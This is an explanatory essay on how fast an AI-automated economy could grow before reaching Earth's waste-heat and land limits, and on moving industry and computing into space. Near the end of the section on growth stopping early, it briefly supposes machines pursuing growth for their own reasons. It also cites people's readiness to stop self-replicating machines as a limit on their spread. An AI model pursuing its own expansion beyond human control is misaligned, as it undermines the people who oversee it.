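The limits worked out so far lie between about five and thirteen doublings above present energy use.

| Limit | Power (TW) | Multiple of present use | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 watt per square metre of added heat | 510 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Added heat that eventually warms the Earth by 1°C | 640 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Rough habitability limit (10 watts per square metre) | 5,100 | 255 | 8.0 |
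| All land under solar panels | 6,000 | 300 | 8.2 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 12,300–25,700 | 615–1,285 | 9.3–10.3 |
| All absorbed sunlight | 121,000 | 6,050 | 12.6 |

The heat limits assume that all the energy becomes added heat, as it does with reactors. Solar panels on grassland add only half a watt of heat per watt of electricity, so an economy running on them could double once more before reaching each heat limit. No economy could reach the limit in the last row with real solar cells.

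### Energy per person

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that very efficient solar panels might harvest 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. That is 10,000 to 20,000 TW, or 9 to 10 doublings of present energy use. Divided among 8 billion people, it is 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which he rounds to a million. If machines became as efficient as human brains (20 watts) and bodies (100 watts), a million watts could run either 50,000 computers that each did the work of a brain or 10,000 human-sized robots.

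He also puts a price on this labour. A professional who earned $100 an hour and never stopped working would make $876,000 a year, so 50,000 of them would make about $44 billion. Nobody would be that rich, because such plentiful labour would be cheap. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to plummet compared with the price of toast.

Shulman's budget is at the high end of what the Earth could withstand. Reactors that released 10,000 TW of heat would add about 20 watts per square metre, twice the rough habitability limit. Solar panels would add less heat, but if they produced 40 watts per square metre, they would have to cover all the land and more than a quarter of the ocean. Shulman has in mind cells that are 40 or 50 percent efficient, which would need an area roughly equal to all the land. A society that limited warming from reactor heat to one degree would have 80,000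 watts per person, enough for 4,000 of the computers or 800 of the robots.

Robert Freitas, who studies microscopic machines, had calculated a similar budget from the heat limit decades earlier. His *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) used the Earth's energy balance to limit the total mass of tiny robots that could be active at once to the heat the planet can tolerate divided by the power each kilogram of robots uses. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Understanding nanotech* (1999), Robert Bradbury reported that Freitas's limit was 100 to 1,000 kilowatts per person. For 8 billion people, that is 800 to 8,000 TW, or 5.3 to 8.6 doublings. Shulman's million watts is the top of this range. Another participant had suggested 10,000 kilowatts per person on energy grounds alone, which would be 80,000 TW, three times the higher runaway threshold.

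Heat also affects how fast self-replicating machines could safely spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) considered machines that copy themselves by consuming living things, and estimated that this takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Machines that converted all 1.1 trillion tonnes of the world's dry biomass in a year would therefore release an average of 3,500 TW, or 7 watts per square metre, rising to 42,000 TW if they took a month.

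Peter McCluskey (2000) objected on another mailing list that Freitas had assumed the heat would hold the machines back by forcing them to work at higher temperatures. The objection is fair, because machines that tolerate heat better than people do could keep multiplying after the Earth had become uninhabitable. Freitas's limit therefore describes what people can survive more than what machines can do. Freitas thought the most important limit on the machines' spread was people's readiness to stop them.

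### Counting robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar get many more doublings because they count robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they suppose that humanoid robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10,000 TW. That would power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each. People had built fewer than 100,000 by 2025, so the number could grow a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings.

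This is the same ceiling as the lower end of Shulman's range, which is only 9 doublings above present energy use. The number of doublings differs because this count starts with a hundred thousand robots, which at 100 watts each use 10 megawatts, or one two-millionth of the world's energy use. Their number would have to double 21 times before they used as much energy as the world does now, and 9 more times to reach the ceiling.

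The Earth could probably not hold 100 trillion robots. There would be one for every 1.5 square metres of land, and if each weighed 60 kilograms, their total weight would be more than five times that of everything people have built. They would also leave no energy for the mines and factories that made them. Binder assumes that a working robot uses about 1 kilowatt, ten times the 100 watts assumed here, and that higher figure would remove 3.3 of the 30 doublings.

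### How fast an automated economy could double

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates that robots could at first double in about a year. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value had been new buildings and equipment, they could have duplicated their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less. This leaves out the cost of human labour, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh it.

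The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and as well as the best workers could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's prices are based on spreading a factory's own cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to recover its cost much sooner, and builders would have to finish new ones quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They trust this method less than the other and call the whole paper a rough research note.

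Binder's calculation is far more detailed. The US government's input-output tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment each one holds. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he used them to find the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate this rate. If it is *g* per year, the doubling time is

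$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

The table shows how his estimate changes as he adds each cost. He assumes factories run day and night, except during maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Plus robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Plus mining and fossil fuels at twice the capital cost | 0.70 | 1.0 |
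| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Replacing the workers would slow growth only a little. A $30,000 robot that did $30 of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A server would pay for itself in about a week, using Binder's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. Even if both the robots and the computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about a year and a half, before accounting for the later rows of the table.

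Consumption makes the most difference, and it depends on choices nobody can predict. The last row comes from a standard economic model of how people weigh spending now against having more later. In his more recent article, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He thinks countries and companies would reinvest more than that to keep up with their rivals.

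Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth. Binder's estimate of the growth rate, before allowing for delays and consumption, falls from 0.79 per year to 0.50 with nuclear power (a doubling time of 1.4 years) and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage (1.5 years). Four hours of storage would not last the night, so a real solar economy built with today's equipment would grow even more slowly. Binder now puts the doubling time of an all-electric economy closer to two years than one. This figure is more relevant to the land limit, because only a solar economy would need to cover the land.

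### Faster methods of production

Manufacturers chose today's methods to save labour, but if labour were nearly free, other methods would let an economy grow faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that existing or historical methods, chosen for rapid growth, could double the economy every four to eight months. Automated firms would need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. They could also build cheaper machines that wore out sooner. An economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger by the end of a 30-year machine's life, so durability would be worth little.

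Some of the gain would come from old methods. An American steel mill in 1947 used more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder finds that the fastest possible growth rate of the US economy, if labour were free, has more than halved since then. The evidence is weaker for products that have changed greatly, and he warns that several of the gains depend on uncertain assumptions.

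Delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose that each unit of equipment could make *a* units of new equipment a year, but that these took *τ* years to install. The growth rate then satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With *a* = 1 and a delay of six months, the doubling time is about a year, compared with 8 months without the delay. Making the equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time to only about three months, compared with 25 days without the delay. Very fast growth therefore requires factories that are quick to build as well as productive. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

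Energy production could speed up more than any other part of the economy. The energy payback time is the energy spent on building a power source divided by the power it delivers. For today's silicon panels, it is about a year. Binder's thin solar film, with its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, would take about 0.9 megajoules to build for each watt delivered, so its payback time would be 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to make and install everything, he finds that the system could double in about 16 days. His other designs would double in 9 to 23 days if all production is in one place, and in up to about a month with long transport delays.

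These are lower bounds on how long energy production takes to double, and the rest of the economy could take much longer. When Binder made all energy free in his model of existing technology, the doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half months, because making machine tools and steel then held back growth. Robots and computer chips also have long supply chains that are much harder to analyse than a power line.

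Shulman extrapolates from past progress to a doubling time of about a month for energy. He says the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, and that the best thin-film panels in sunny deserts already generate as much energy as it took to make them in about two-thirds of a year. Another tenfold reduction in that time would bring it close to a month. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an even faster doubling time of a week.

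Biology shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The interviewer objected to Shulman that larger and more complex organisms generally take longer. Shulman replied that wild animals grow slowly partly because they have to find food, and that farmers have bred chickens that become enormous in six weeks. A new robot can also receive a full copy of a trained mind, while each human child has to learn everything again. However, animals don't have to make computer chips, so these examples don't show that an industry that does could double as quickly.

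### If growth speeds up

Production usually gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same output could buy twice as many, so their growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar think the cost would halve after one to five doublings in the number of robots. The historical figure for the whole economy is about three doublings.

Suppose that the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. When *n* is a multiple of three, the total time in years is

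$$t = 6\left(1 - 2^{-n/3}\right)$$

The total stays below six years however large *n* is. The formula allows infinite growth in a finite time, so any real economy would depart from it at some point. In Davidson and Hadshar's extrapolation, the doubling time when robots reach the Earth's carrying capacity is a few days under cautious assumptions and less than a second under the most aggressive ones. They suggest days or weeks as a sensible limit on the doubling time.

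### Changing over takes years

Even if machines could do all human work tomorrow, the economy would not immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too little machinery. Machinery is 1.1 percent of American output today, but it would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Machine-tool factories would first have to make more machine tools.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change industry by industry, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production could double within months. Energy would be the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. With half of output saved and an average delay of six months before new equipment starts work, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. If only 30 percent were saved and the delay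 were a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

Taking apart existing buildings and machines for their components would save a few months at most. People still need most of them, and much of the rest is housing and shops, which are of little use for building factories. But the changeover might be partly complete before machines could do all the work, because investors would already be building robots and data centres.

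Robots themselves could multiply faster at first, because carmakers and other manufacturers can switch existing factories to making robots. That works only until robots make up a large part of production. In Binder's model, there are about 20 million robots after four years. If the number started at 100,000, that would be 7.6 doublings, or about one every six months.

### The time to each limit

Multiplying the number of doublings in the first table by a doubling time gives the time to each limit. In the accelerating column, the doubling time starts at one year and shortens as described above.

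| Limit | Doublings | 30 years each | 2 years each | 1 year each | 1 month each | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 watt per square metre | 4.7 | 141 years | 9.4 years | 4.7 years | 5 months | 3.9 years |
| Rough habitability limit | 8.0 | 240 years | 16 years | 8 years | 8 months | 5.0 years |
| All land under panels | 8.2 | 246 years | 16 years | 8.2 years | 8 months | 5.1 years |
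| Runaway greenhouse | 9.3–10.3 | 280–310 years | 19–21 years | 9–10 years | 9–10 months | 5.3–5.4 years |
| All absorbed sunlight | 12.6 | 378 years | 25 years | 12.6 years | 13 months | 5.7 years |

The 30-year column is close to the pace of the past 75 years. The two-year column fits an all-electric economy with today's technology, or one that consumes much of what it makes. The one-year column is a reasonable central case for a fully automated economy that keeps reinvesting. A doubling time of one month would need much better technology throughout industry, so an economy would probably reach it only after several slower doublings, if at all.

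The table leaves out the slower early doublings. If the first two doublings of energy production took 4.3 and 2.3 years and later ones took a year each, every figure in the one-year column would rise by 4.6 years, and panels would cover all the land after almost 13 years. In the accelerating case, most of the time passes before the fifth doubling, and industry's added heat then rises from 1 watt per square metre to the rough habitability limit in a little over a year.

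All these times are counted from when machines can do practically all the work, and nobody knows when that will be. In 2024 Shulman thought the transition would more likely than not begin within 20 years. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year, which is enough to double output in about 2.6 years.

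### Reasons the limits might come later

Growth would probably slow as an economy neared a limit, because the best sites and ores would already be in use. A common way to model this is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP\left(1-\frac{P}{L}\right)$$

where *P* is power use, *L* is the limit and *r* is the growth rate when the limit is far away. If power use starts at 20 TW and at first doubles every year, it reaches 90 percent of the 6,000 TW land limit after 11.4 years. At a constant growth rate, it would take 8.1 years. The slowdown delays the end by a few years but does not lower the ceiling. It would also give people somewhat more warning than a constant growth rate would.

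Firms might take years to adopt the new machines even after they work. Binder points out that a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about whether suitable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He also expects adoption to be faster than it was for cars or railways, because an AI that can do a person's job fits into an existing company much as a new employee does.

Shulman thinks regulation in one country would mostly move growth elsewhere, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a historical example that supports this view. England tried to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. In an interview summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any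 country to hold back for long. If an economy doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival has four times the production.

The case for delay is stronger than the English example suggests, because governments would have reasons to fear very fast growth as well as to want it. Shulman thinks that even people who favour growth might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month, if this made accidents and wars less likely. All the major powers would have to agree to slow down, and he is reasonably hopeful that they could avoid the highest possible speed. Moving from the one-month column to the one-year column would give them 12 times as long to respond to each problem.

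### Reasons growth might stop at a lower level

If machines could never do some essential task, the number of workers would limit production however many machines there were. Binder gives the example of an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. If energy use grew in proportion, it would double 4.3 times, to 400 TW, which would add just under 1 watt per square metre. Binder expects machines to take over the last tasks by then, in which case the shortage of workers would at most delay growth. If machines never could, growth would stop near that point.

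Erdil and Besiroglu have a more general formula for this effect. If machines make every other task practically unlimited, output can rise by a factor of

$$f^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *f* is the share of tasks left to people, and *σ*, which must be below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the formula gives Binder's factor of 20 for *f* = 0.05. With *σ* at 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output could rise 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings. With *σ* at one-third and a quarter of tasks left, it could rise only eightfold, or three doublings. They consider this last case pessimistic, though it could arise if people did not trust AI enough to let it make important decisions.

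Industrial growth depends on a narrower economy than the one in their formula. Making more robots requires mines, factories and power stations, but not singers or babysitters. People could keep many jobs without limiting industrial growth, as long as machines could do all the work of making machines.

Weak demand could also end growth early. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so if energy use rose in step with output, it would reach about 200 TW. People might want much more than that, including goods that don't exist yet, but there is a limit to how much each person can use. Reaching the higher limits would probably require another source of demand, such as military competition, vast amounts of computing, or machines pursuing growth for their own reasons.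 Military competition may be the strongest of these, because each side's demand for weapons rises with what its rivals have.

Land and energy also lower the final level, but they do little to prevent rapid growth before the economy reaches it. Erdil and Besiroglu compare 44,000 TW of sunlight with 40 TW of energy use and conclude that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Their figure for sunlight is about a quarter of what actually reaches the Earth, and their figure for energy use is twice the present level, so they understate the room for growth by three doublings. They also put built-up areas at about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about six doublings. Allowing for both limits, they conclude that the world economy could grow at least 100-fold even if it used resources no more efficiently than today. At 30 percent a year,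 that would take about 18 years.

They therefore judge it unlikely that land, energy or equipment would prevent explosive growth. They had begun with a rougher estimate of 40 percent, based on how rarely a new bottleneck has stopped growth from accelerating in the past. There have been too few bottlenecks to support a precise probability, so the physical figures are better evidence. Those figures are also compatible with strict limits on the size of the economy. At one doubling a year, a 100-fold expansion would take less than seven years.

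An international cap on added heat of 1 watt per square metre would stop the growth of heat-producing energy use after 4.7 doublings, 3.3 doublings before the rough habitability limit. If energy use grew at its historical pace, governments that missed the cap would have a century to correct the mistake before reaching that limit. If it doubled every year, they would have a little over three years, which is shorter than the four or five years between many national elections.

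## When industry would move into space

The usual argument for moving industry into space starts from a full Earth. It has five premises:

1. A machine economy keeps growing until it reaches a limit on Earth.
2. Nobody finds a cheap way around that limit.
3. Whoever controls the machines still wants more of them.
4. Machines can work in space and make more machines there.
5. The next machine costs less in space than on Earth.

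Kümmel puts the heat barrier at 300 TW and sees factories in orbit, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s, as the way past it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* likewise suggests that a civilisation might spread out to shed its waste heat.

The first two premises are plausible for an economy that doubles every year, which would fill the Earth in about eight years. The third depends on what people or machines choose. The last two depend on engineering and prices, and they could become true long before the Earth is full, or never. Industry would leave early if space became cheaper before the Earth filled up, but growth would stop at the Earth's limit if space stayed more expensive.

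### The energy in the rest of the solar system

Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts 1.73 × 10¹⁷ of them, so the ratio is 2.2 billion, or 31 doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, puts the Earth's share at "around two-billionths", which is about four times too high.

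An economy using 5,100 TW, the rough habitability limit, could double its energy use 36 more times before it used all the Sun's light. Shulman estimated that the Earth could power 50,000 computers as capable as a human brain for each person now alive. A billion times more energy would power 50 trillion per person.

Heat would be much less of a problem in space than on Earth, where all machines share one atmosphere and one surface. Each collector in space radiates its own heat in every direction, and collectors affect each other only when they are packed closely together.

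Materials would be scarcer than sunlight. Surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance with film as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, would take 2.8 × 10²² kilograms of material, about two-fifths of the Moon's mass. The whole asteroid belt would supply less than a tenth of that, so relying on it alone would remove 3.5 of the 31 doublings. Film closer to the Sun would need less area for the same power but would have to withstand more heat. A shell inside the Earth's orbit would also block the Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap.

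### Prices on Earth and in orbit

A firm could move into space before the Earth was full if land, permits or power on the ground cost more than a launch. The comparison depends on how much a satellite weighs for each watt it uses. When SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was buying the AI company xAI, Elon Musk assumed an ambitious 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 10 grams per watt. A satellite twice as heavy for the same power would double every cost in the table. The table spreads the launch cost over five years of continuous operation. The last column shows the yearly land rent that would add the same amount to the cost of solar power on the ground, at 40 watts per square metre.

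| Launch price ($ per kg) | Launch cost per watt | Launch cost per MWh | Equivalent rent per hectare a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $15 | $342 | $1,200,000 |
| 500 | $5 | $114 | $400,000 |
| 100 | $1 | $23 | $80,000 |
| 30 | $0.30 | $7 | $24,000 |

The first row is close to the lowest prices of recent years. American cropland rents for about $400 a hectare, so the price of land alone is no reason to move industry into space. Even at $30 per kilogram, a price the orbital computing company Starcloud has used in its plans, launching a solar panel would cost as much as renting farmland at 60 times today's rate.

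Computing could leave Earth first because it earns far more per watt than most industries. A data centre full of AI chips costs roughly $40 per watt to build, and launching it at $500 per kilogram would add about an eighth to that cost. A firm might pay that to avoid waiting years for a permit or a grid connection. An aluminium smelter could not afford to move, because it earns perhaps a few dollars a year per watt it uses, and its ore and customers are on the ground.

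A cap on added heat or a ban on building in deserts or at sea would raise the cost of staying on Earth, just as higher rent would. Shulman suggests that a rich society could keep its oceans empty and move into space the energy-intensive industries that produce information and don't need to be near people. Industry might then leave after energy use had doubled once or twice from its present level, instead of eight times.

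### Whether heat from launches would be a limit

Lifting a kilogram into an orbit 500 kilometres up takes at least 33 megajoules. Rockets use far more, because they spend most of their fuel lifting other fuel. SpaceX's Starship carries about 5,000 tonnes of propellant, including some 1,100 tonnes of methane, which releases 50 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. If the rocket delivers 100 tonnes, each kilogram of cargo takes

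$$\frac{1.1\times10^{6}\ \text{kg} \times 50\ \text{MJ/kg}}{10^{5}\ \text{kg}} = 550\ \text{MJ}$$

Nearly all of that becomes heat on Earth. Making the methane from electricity would roughly double the figure.

A budget of 1 watt per square metre allows 510 terawatts of waste heat, or 1.6 × 10²² joules a year. If launches used the entire budget, they could lift 29 billion tonnes a year, about as much as people now add to the world's stock of buildings, roads and machines. That would take nine Starship launches every second. Heat doesn't limit launches at any proposed scale. SpaceX plans to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which at 100 kilowatts per tonne would require launching a million tonnes a year. Those launches would release an average of 17 gigawatts of heat, or 0.00003 watts per square metre.

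Launching a computer into space also adds less heat to Earth than running it on the ground for more than three weeks. At 10 grams per watt of capacity, a launch releases 5.5 megajoules per watt. A reactor on Earth powering the same computer would continuously release 3 watts of heat for each watt of capacity.

Rocket exhaust would become a problem sooner. Each launch with fossil methane emits about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so launching 29 billion tonnes of cargo would produce more than 20 times the world's present fossil emissions. Methane made from captured carbon dioxide would avoid this, but rockets would still put soot, water vapour and nitrogen oxides into the upper atmosphere. Dead satellites add metal when they burn up. A million satellites of 1.75 tonnes each, replaced every five years, would bring down 350,000 tonnes a year, roughly ten to twenty times the mass of natural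 dust and rock that enters the atmosphere.

Industry on the Moon would avoid most of this. Leaving the Moon takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 62 for the Earth. The Moon has no air, so an electric track could throw cargo into space without a rocket, and the waste heat would stay on the Moon.

### Seed factories

A lunar industry could make some of its equipment on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, describes a factory that would copy itself. Robots would dig up lunar soil, furnaces and chemical plants would separate it into metals, glass and other materials, and workshops would turn these into more robots, furnaces and solar panels. The first set of machines, sent from the Earth, would weigh about 100 tonnes, use roughly 2 megawatts and copy itself in a year.

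Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed a smaller start in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). Their first machines could make only crude tools, and people on Earth would operate them remotely. Each generation of machines would build a better one, using a smaller share of parts from Earth, until the factory needed none. In their model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years would grow to 156 tonnes of equipment, while 41 tonnes could grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes. These results imply average doubling times of about five years and two years, much longer than in the NASA design.

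If a seed uses *S* watts and doubles every *T* years, it overtakes an Earth that has stopped at *L* watts after

$$t = T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{S}\right)$$

With *L* at 5,100 TW and 20 kilowatts per tonne of equipment, the times are:

| Seed | Power | Doublings to overtake the Earth | 6 months each | 1 year each | 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 2 MW | 31 | 16 years | 31 years | 62 years |
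| 40,000 tonnes | 0.8 GW | 23 | 11 years | 23 years | 45 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 20 GW | 18 | 9 years | 18 years | 36 years |

Industry in space would eventually overtake industry on Earth, however small it started, because it would still be growing after industry on Earth had stopped. If it doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger than industry on Earth ten years after overtaking it.

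Sending the seed early gains little if industry grows as fast on Earth as in space. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would weigh about 26,000 tonnes after eight years. By then, an Earth economy that had also doubled every year would be 256 times its present size and could probably launch far more than 26,000 tonnes in a few months. Launching a million tonnes in year eight would let space industry overtake industry on Earth in year 26, five years sooner than if only the early seed had been sent. An early seed is worth more if machines multiply faster in space than on Earth, if its owners learn things they could not learn on Earth, or if arriving first gives them a right to stay.

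The hardest part of moving industry to the Moon is making everything it needs there. Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but very little carbon, nitrogen or copper, and a chip factory needs thousands of specialised machines and chemicals. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, even on Earth. But a lunar factory could grow very large while importing a few percent of its mass. Delivering cargo to the Moon takes roughly ten times as much propellant as delivering it to low orbit, because tankers have to refuel the ship on the way. Even so, the launch budget of 1 watt per square metre would allow almost 3 billion tonnes of cargo a year. If imports made up 1 percent of new equipment, lunar industry could add 5,800 TW a year, more than the whole Earth could safely use.

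### Orbital data centres in 2026

Computing is the first industry to plan a move into space, while the world uses less than half a percent of the energy the Earth could withstand. In November 2025 Starcloud put an Nvidia AI chip in orbit and trained a small language model on it. Google followed with Project Suncatcher. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a prototype satellite built with the imaging company Planet went up on 1 October 2026, carrying four of Google's AI chips. The test is meant to show how the chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. At the end of the month, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first answer from an AI running on one of the chips.

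Google is testing AI chips in space because of the sunlight there. A solar panel in low orbit can generate up to eight times as much power as one on Earth, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). The figure is reasonable because some orbits are nearly always in full sunlight, at 1,361 watts per square metre. A sunny site on the ground averages about 200, and panels there lose a further fifth of their output to dust and heat.

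SpaceX's plans are far larger. On 30 January 2026 the company asked permission to launch up to a million satellites, according to a public notice from the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator. SpaceX called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. Its later filing, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), gives more immediate reasons: surging demand for AI computing, abundant solar energy and cooling by radiation. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, adds that the company wants to get around the physical and regulatory limits on ground-based data centres.

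The FCC licensed the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall 2026) reports that on 1 December Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its newest AI computer that it redesigned for space with SpaceX. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan 2026), written for the trading site, says the full constellation could carry 175 gigawatts of computing. That is about three times the average power the world's data centres used in 2025, but less than 1 percent of world energy use.

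The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build all one million satellites. The first isn't due until November 2033, and SpaceX posted no bond that it would lose if it failed (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). The licence requires all million by 2040 (Inquisitr, 2026, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*). SpaceX may start much sooner, possibly in 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*).

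Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says that adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year, which could carry about 1.5 gigawatts of computing at 100 tonnes per launch, and the rocket has reached orbit twice. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, but the company wants to put nearly all of them higher. In four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground.

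Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the figures for launches and deadlines come from official documents. These figures are good evidence against a million satellites in the next few years, but weaker evidence about an economy with robot labour, which could build rockets and launch sites much faster. Even a threefold cost difference could disappear after a few doublings of production.

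### Cooling in a vacuum

Heat may be the biggest obstacle to Google's project, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth*. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from chips. A satellite can lose it only by radiation, so it needs a radiator with an area of

$$A = \frac{P}{2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4}$$

where *P* is the heat, *T* is the radiator's temperature, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *ε* is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. The 2 is there because a flat radiator has two faces. At 60°C, with *ε* at 0.9, each square metre sheds about 1,250 watts. A Starmind satellite with 175 kilowatts of computing would need about 140 square metres, and slightly more to allow for the warmth it receives from the Earth.

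Its solar panels would have to cover about 500 square metres, so the radiator would be less than a third of their size. Cooling is therefore physically possible, but it is difficult in practice. Pumps have to carry heat from densely packed chips to a large, thin radiator, which has to survive years of impacts from tiny meteoroids. All this equipment adds weight, and replacing a failed pump or chip is expensive. Running the radiator at 100°C would shrink it by more than a third, but chips fail sooner when they are hot.

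### Sending power and goods back to Earth

Satellites could collect sunlight and beam the power to Earth instead of using it in orbit. Japan and other countries with few resources are interested. *Extraterrestrial resources*, a forecast by the Geneva foundation GESDA, predicts demonstrations of continuous transmission but says costs are unlikely to fall far enough for large-scale use.

Beamed power would not raise the Earth's heat limit, because each watt of electricity delivered from orbit releases 1.25 watts of heat on Earth. A heat budget of 1 watt per square metre would allow only about 410 TW of beamed electricity. Industry can escape the limit only if the machines that use the power are in space too.

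Information is the ideal export from space because sending it takes very little energy. Shulman imagines billions of AI researchers running on computers in orbit and sending designs for new drugs back to Earth.

Mining and smelting would move into space mainly to supply other industry there, not to export metal to Earth. A kilogram of metal falling from the Moon reaches the atmosphere at 11 kilometres per second and releases about 60 megajoules as it slows down, though part of this escapes straight to space. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium on Earth takes 54 megajoules of electricity, so importing it from the Moon would save little heat unless the smelter on Earth ran on a reactor, which would triple the heat from smelting.

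### Heat quotas

If waste heat became the limit on Earth, growth in one country would leave less room for growth in others. Shulman suggests heat quotas, and the rule for dividing the total would be very important. A cap of 1 watt per square metre would leave 510 TW to share.

| Basis for the quota | India (TW) | United States (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | 93 | 22 |
| Share of present world output | 18 | 133 |

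An equal share would be 64 kilowatts per person, about 25 times present energy use. The United States would get six times as much under the second rule as under the first, so the two countries would have strong reasons to disagree. Mixing the two rules would be an obvious compromise.

Launch prices would limit the value of a quota, because firms would move into space if quotas cost more than leaving. At $30 per kilogram, launching a computer costs 6 cents a year for each watt it uses. If the computer would otherwise run on a reactor that releases three watts of heat per watt of electricity, its owner would pay at most 2 cents a year per watt of heat, ignoring the other costs of working in orbit. India's 93 TW would then be worth up to $1.9 trillion a year. At $500 per kilogram, it could be worth 17 times as much.

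Each country's heat from reactors would be fairly easy to measure, because reactor output is hard to hide. Solar farms would need more careful rules, since the heat they add depends on the ground beneath them. Countries would also have to agree whether the heat of a beam from orbit counts against the quota of the satellite's owner or of the country that receives it.

### Claiming the solar system first

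No state owns the Moon or the asteroids, and hardly anyone has found it worth the expense to use them. Shulman thinks machines that multiply quickly could change this within a year. If a country's machines doubled every month, a one-year lead would let it multiply them 4,096-fold before its rivals began. By then, its robots might be on the Moon and all the asteroids. The rivals could copy the technology later but could not easily remove the robots, so the gap in resources might be permanent.

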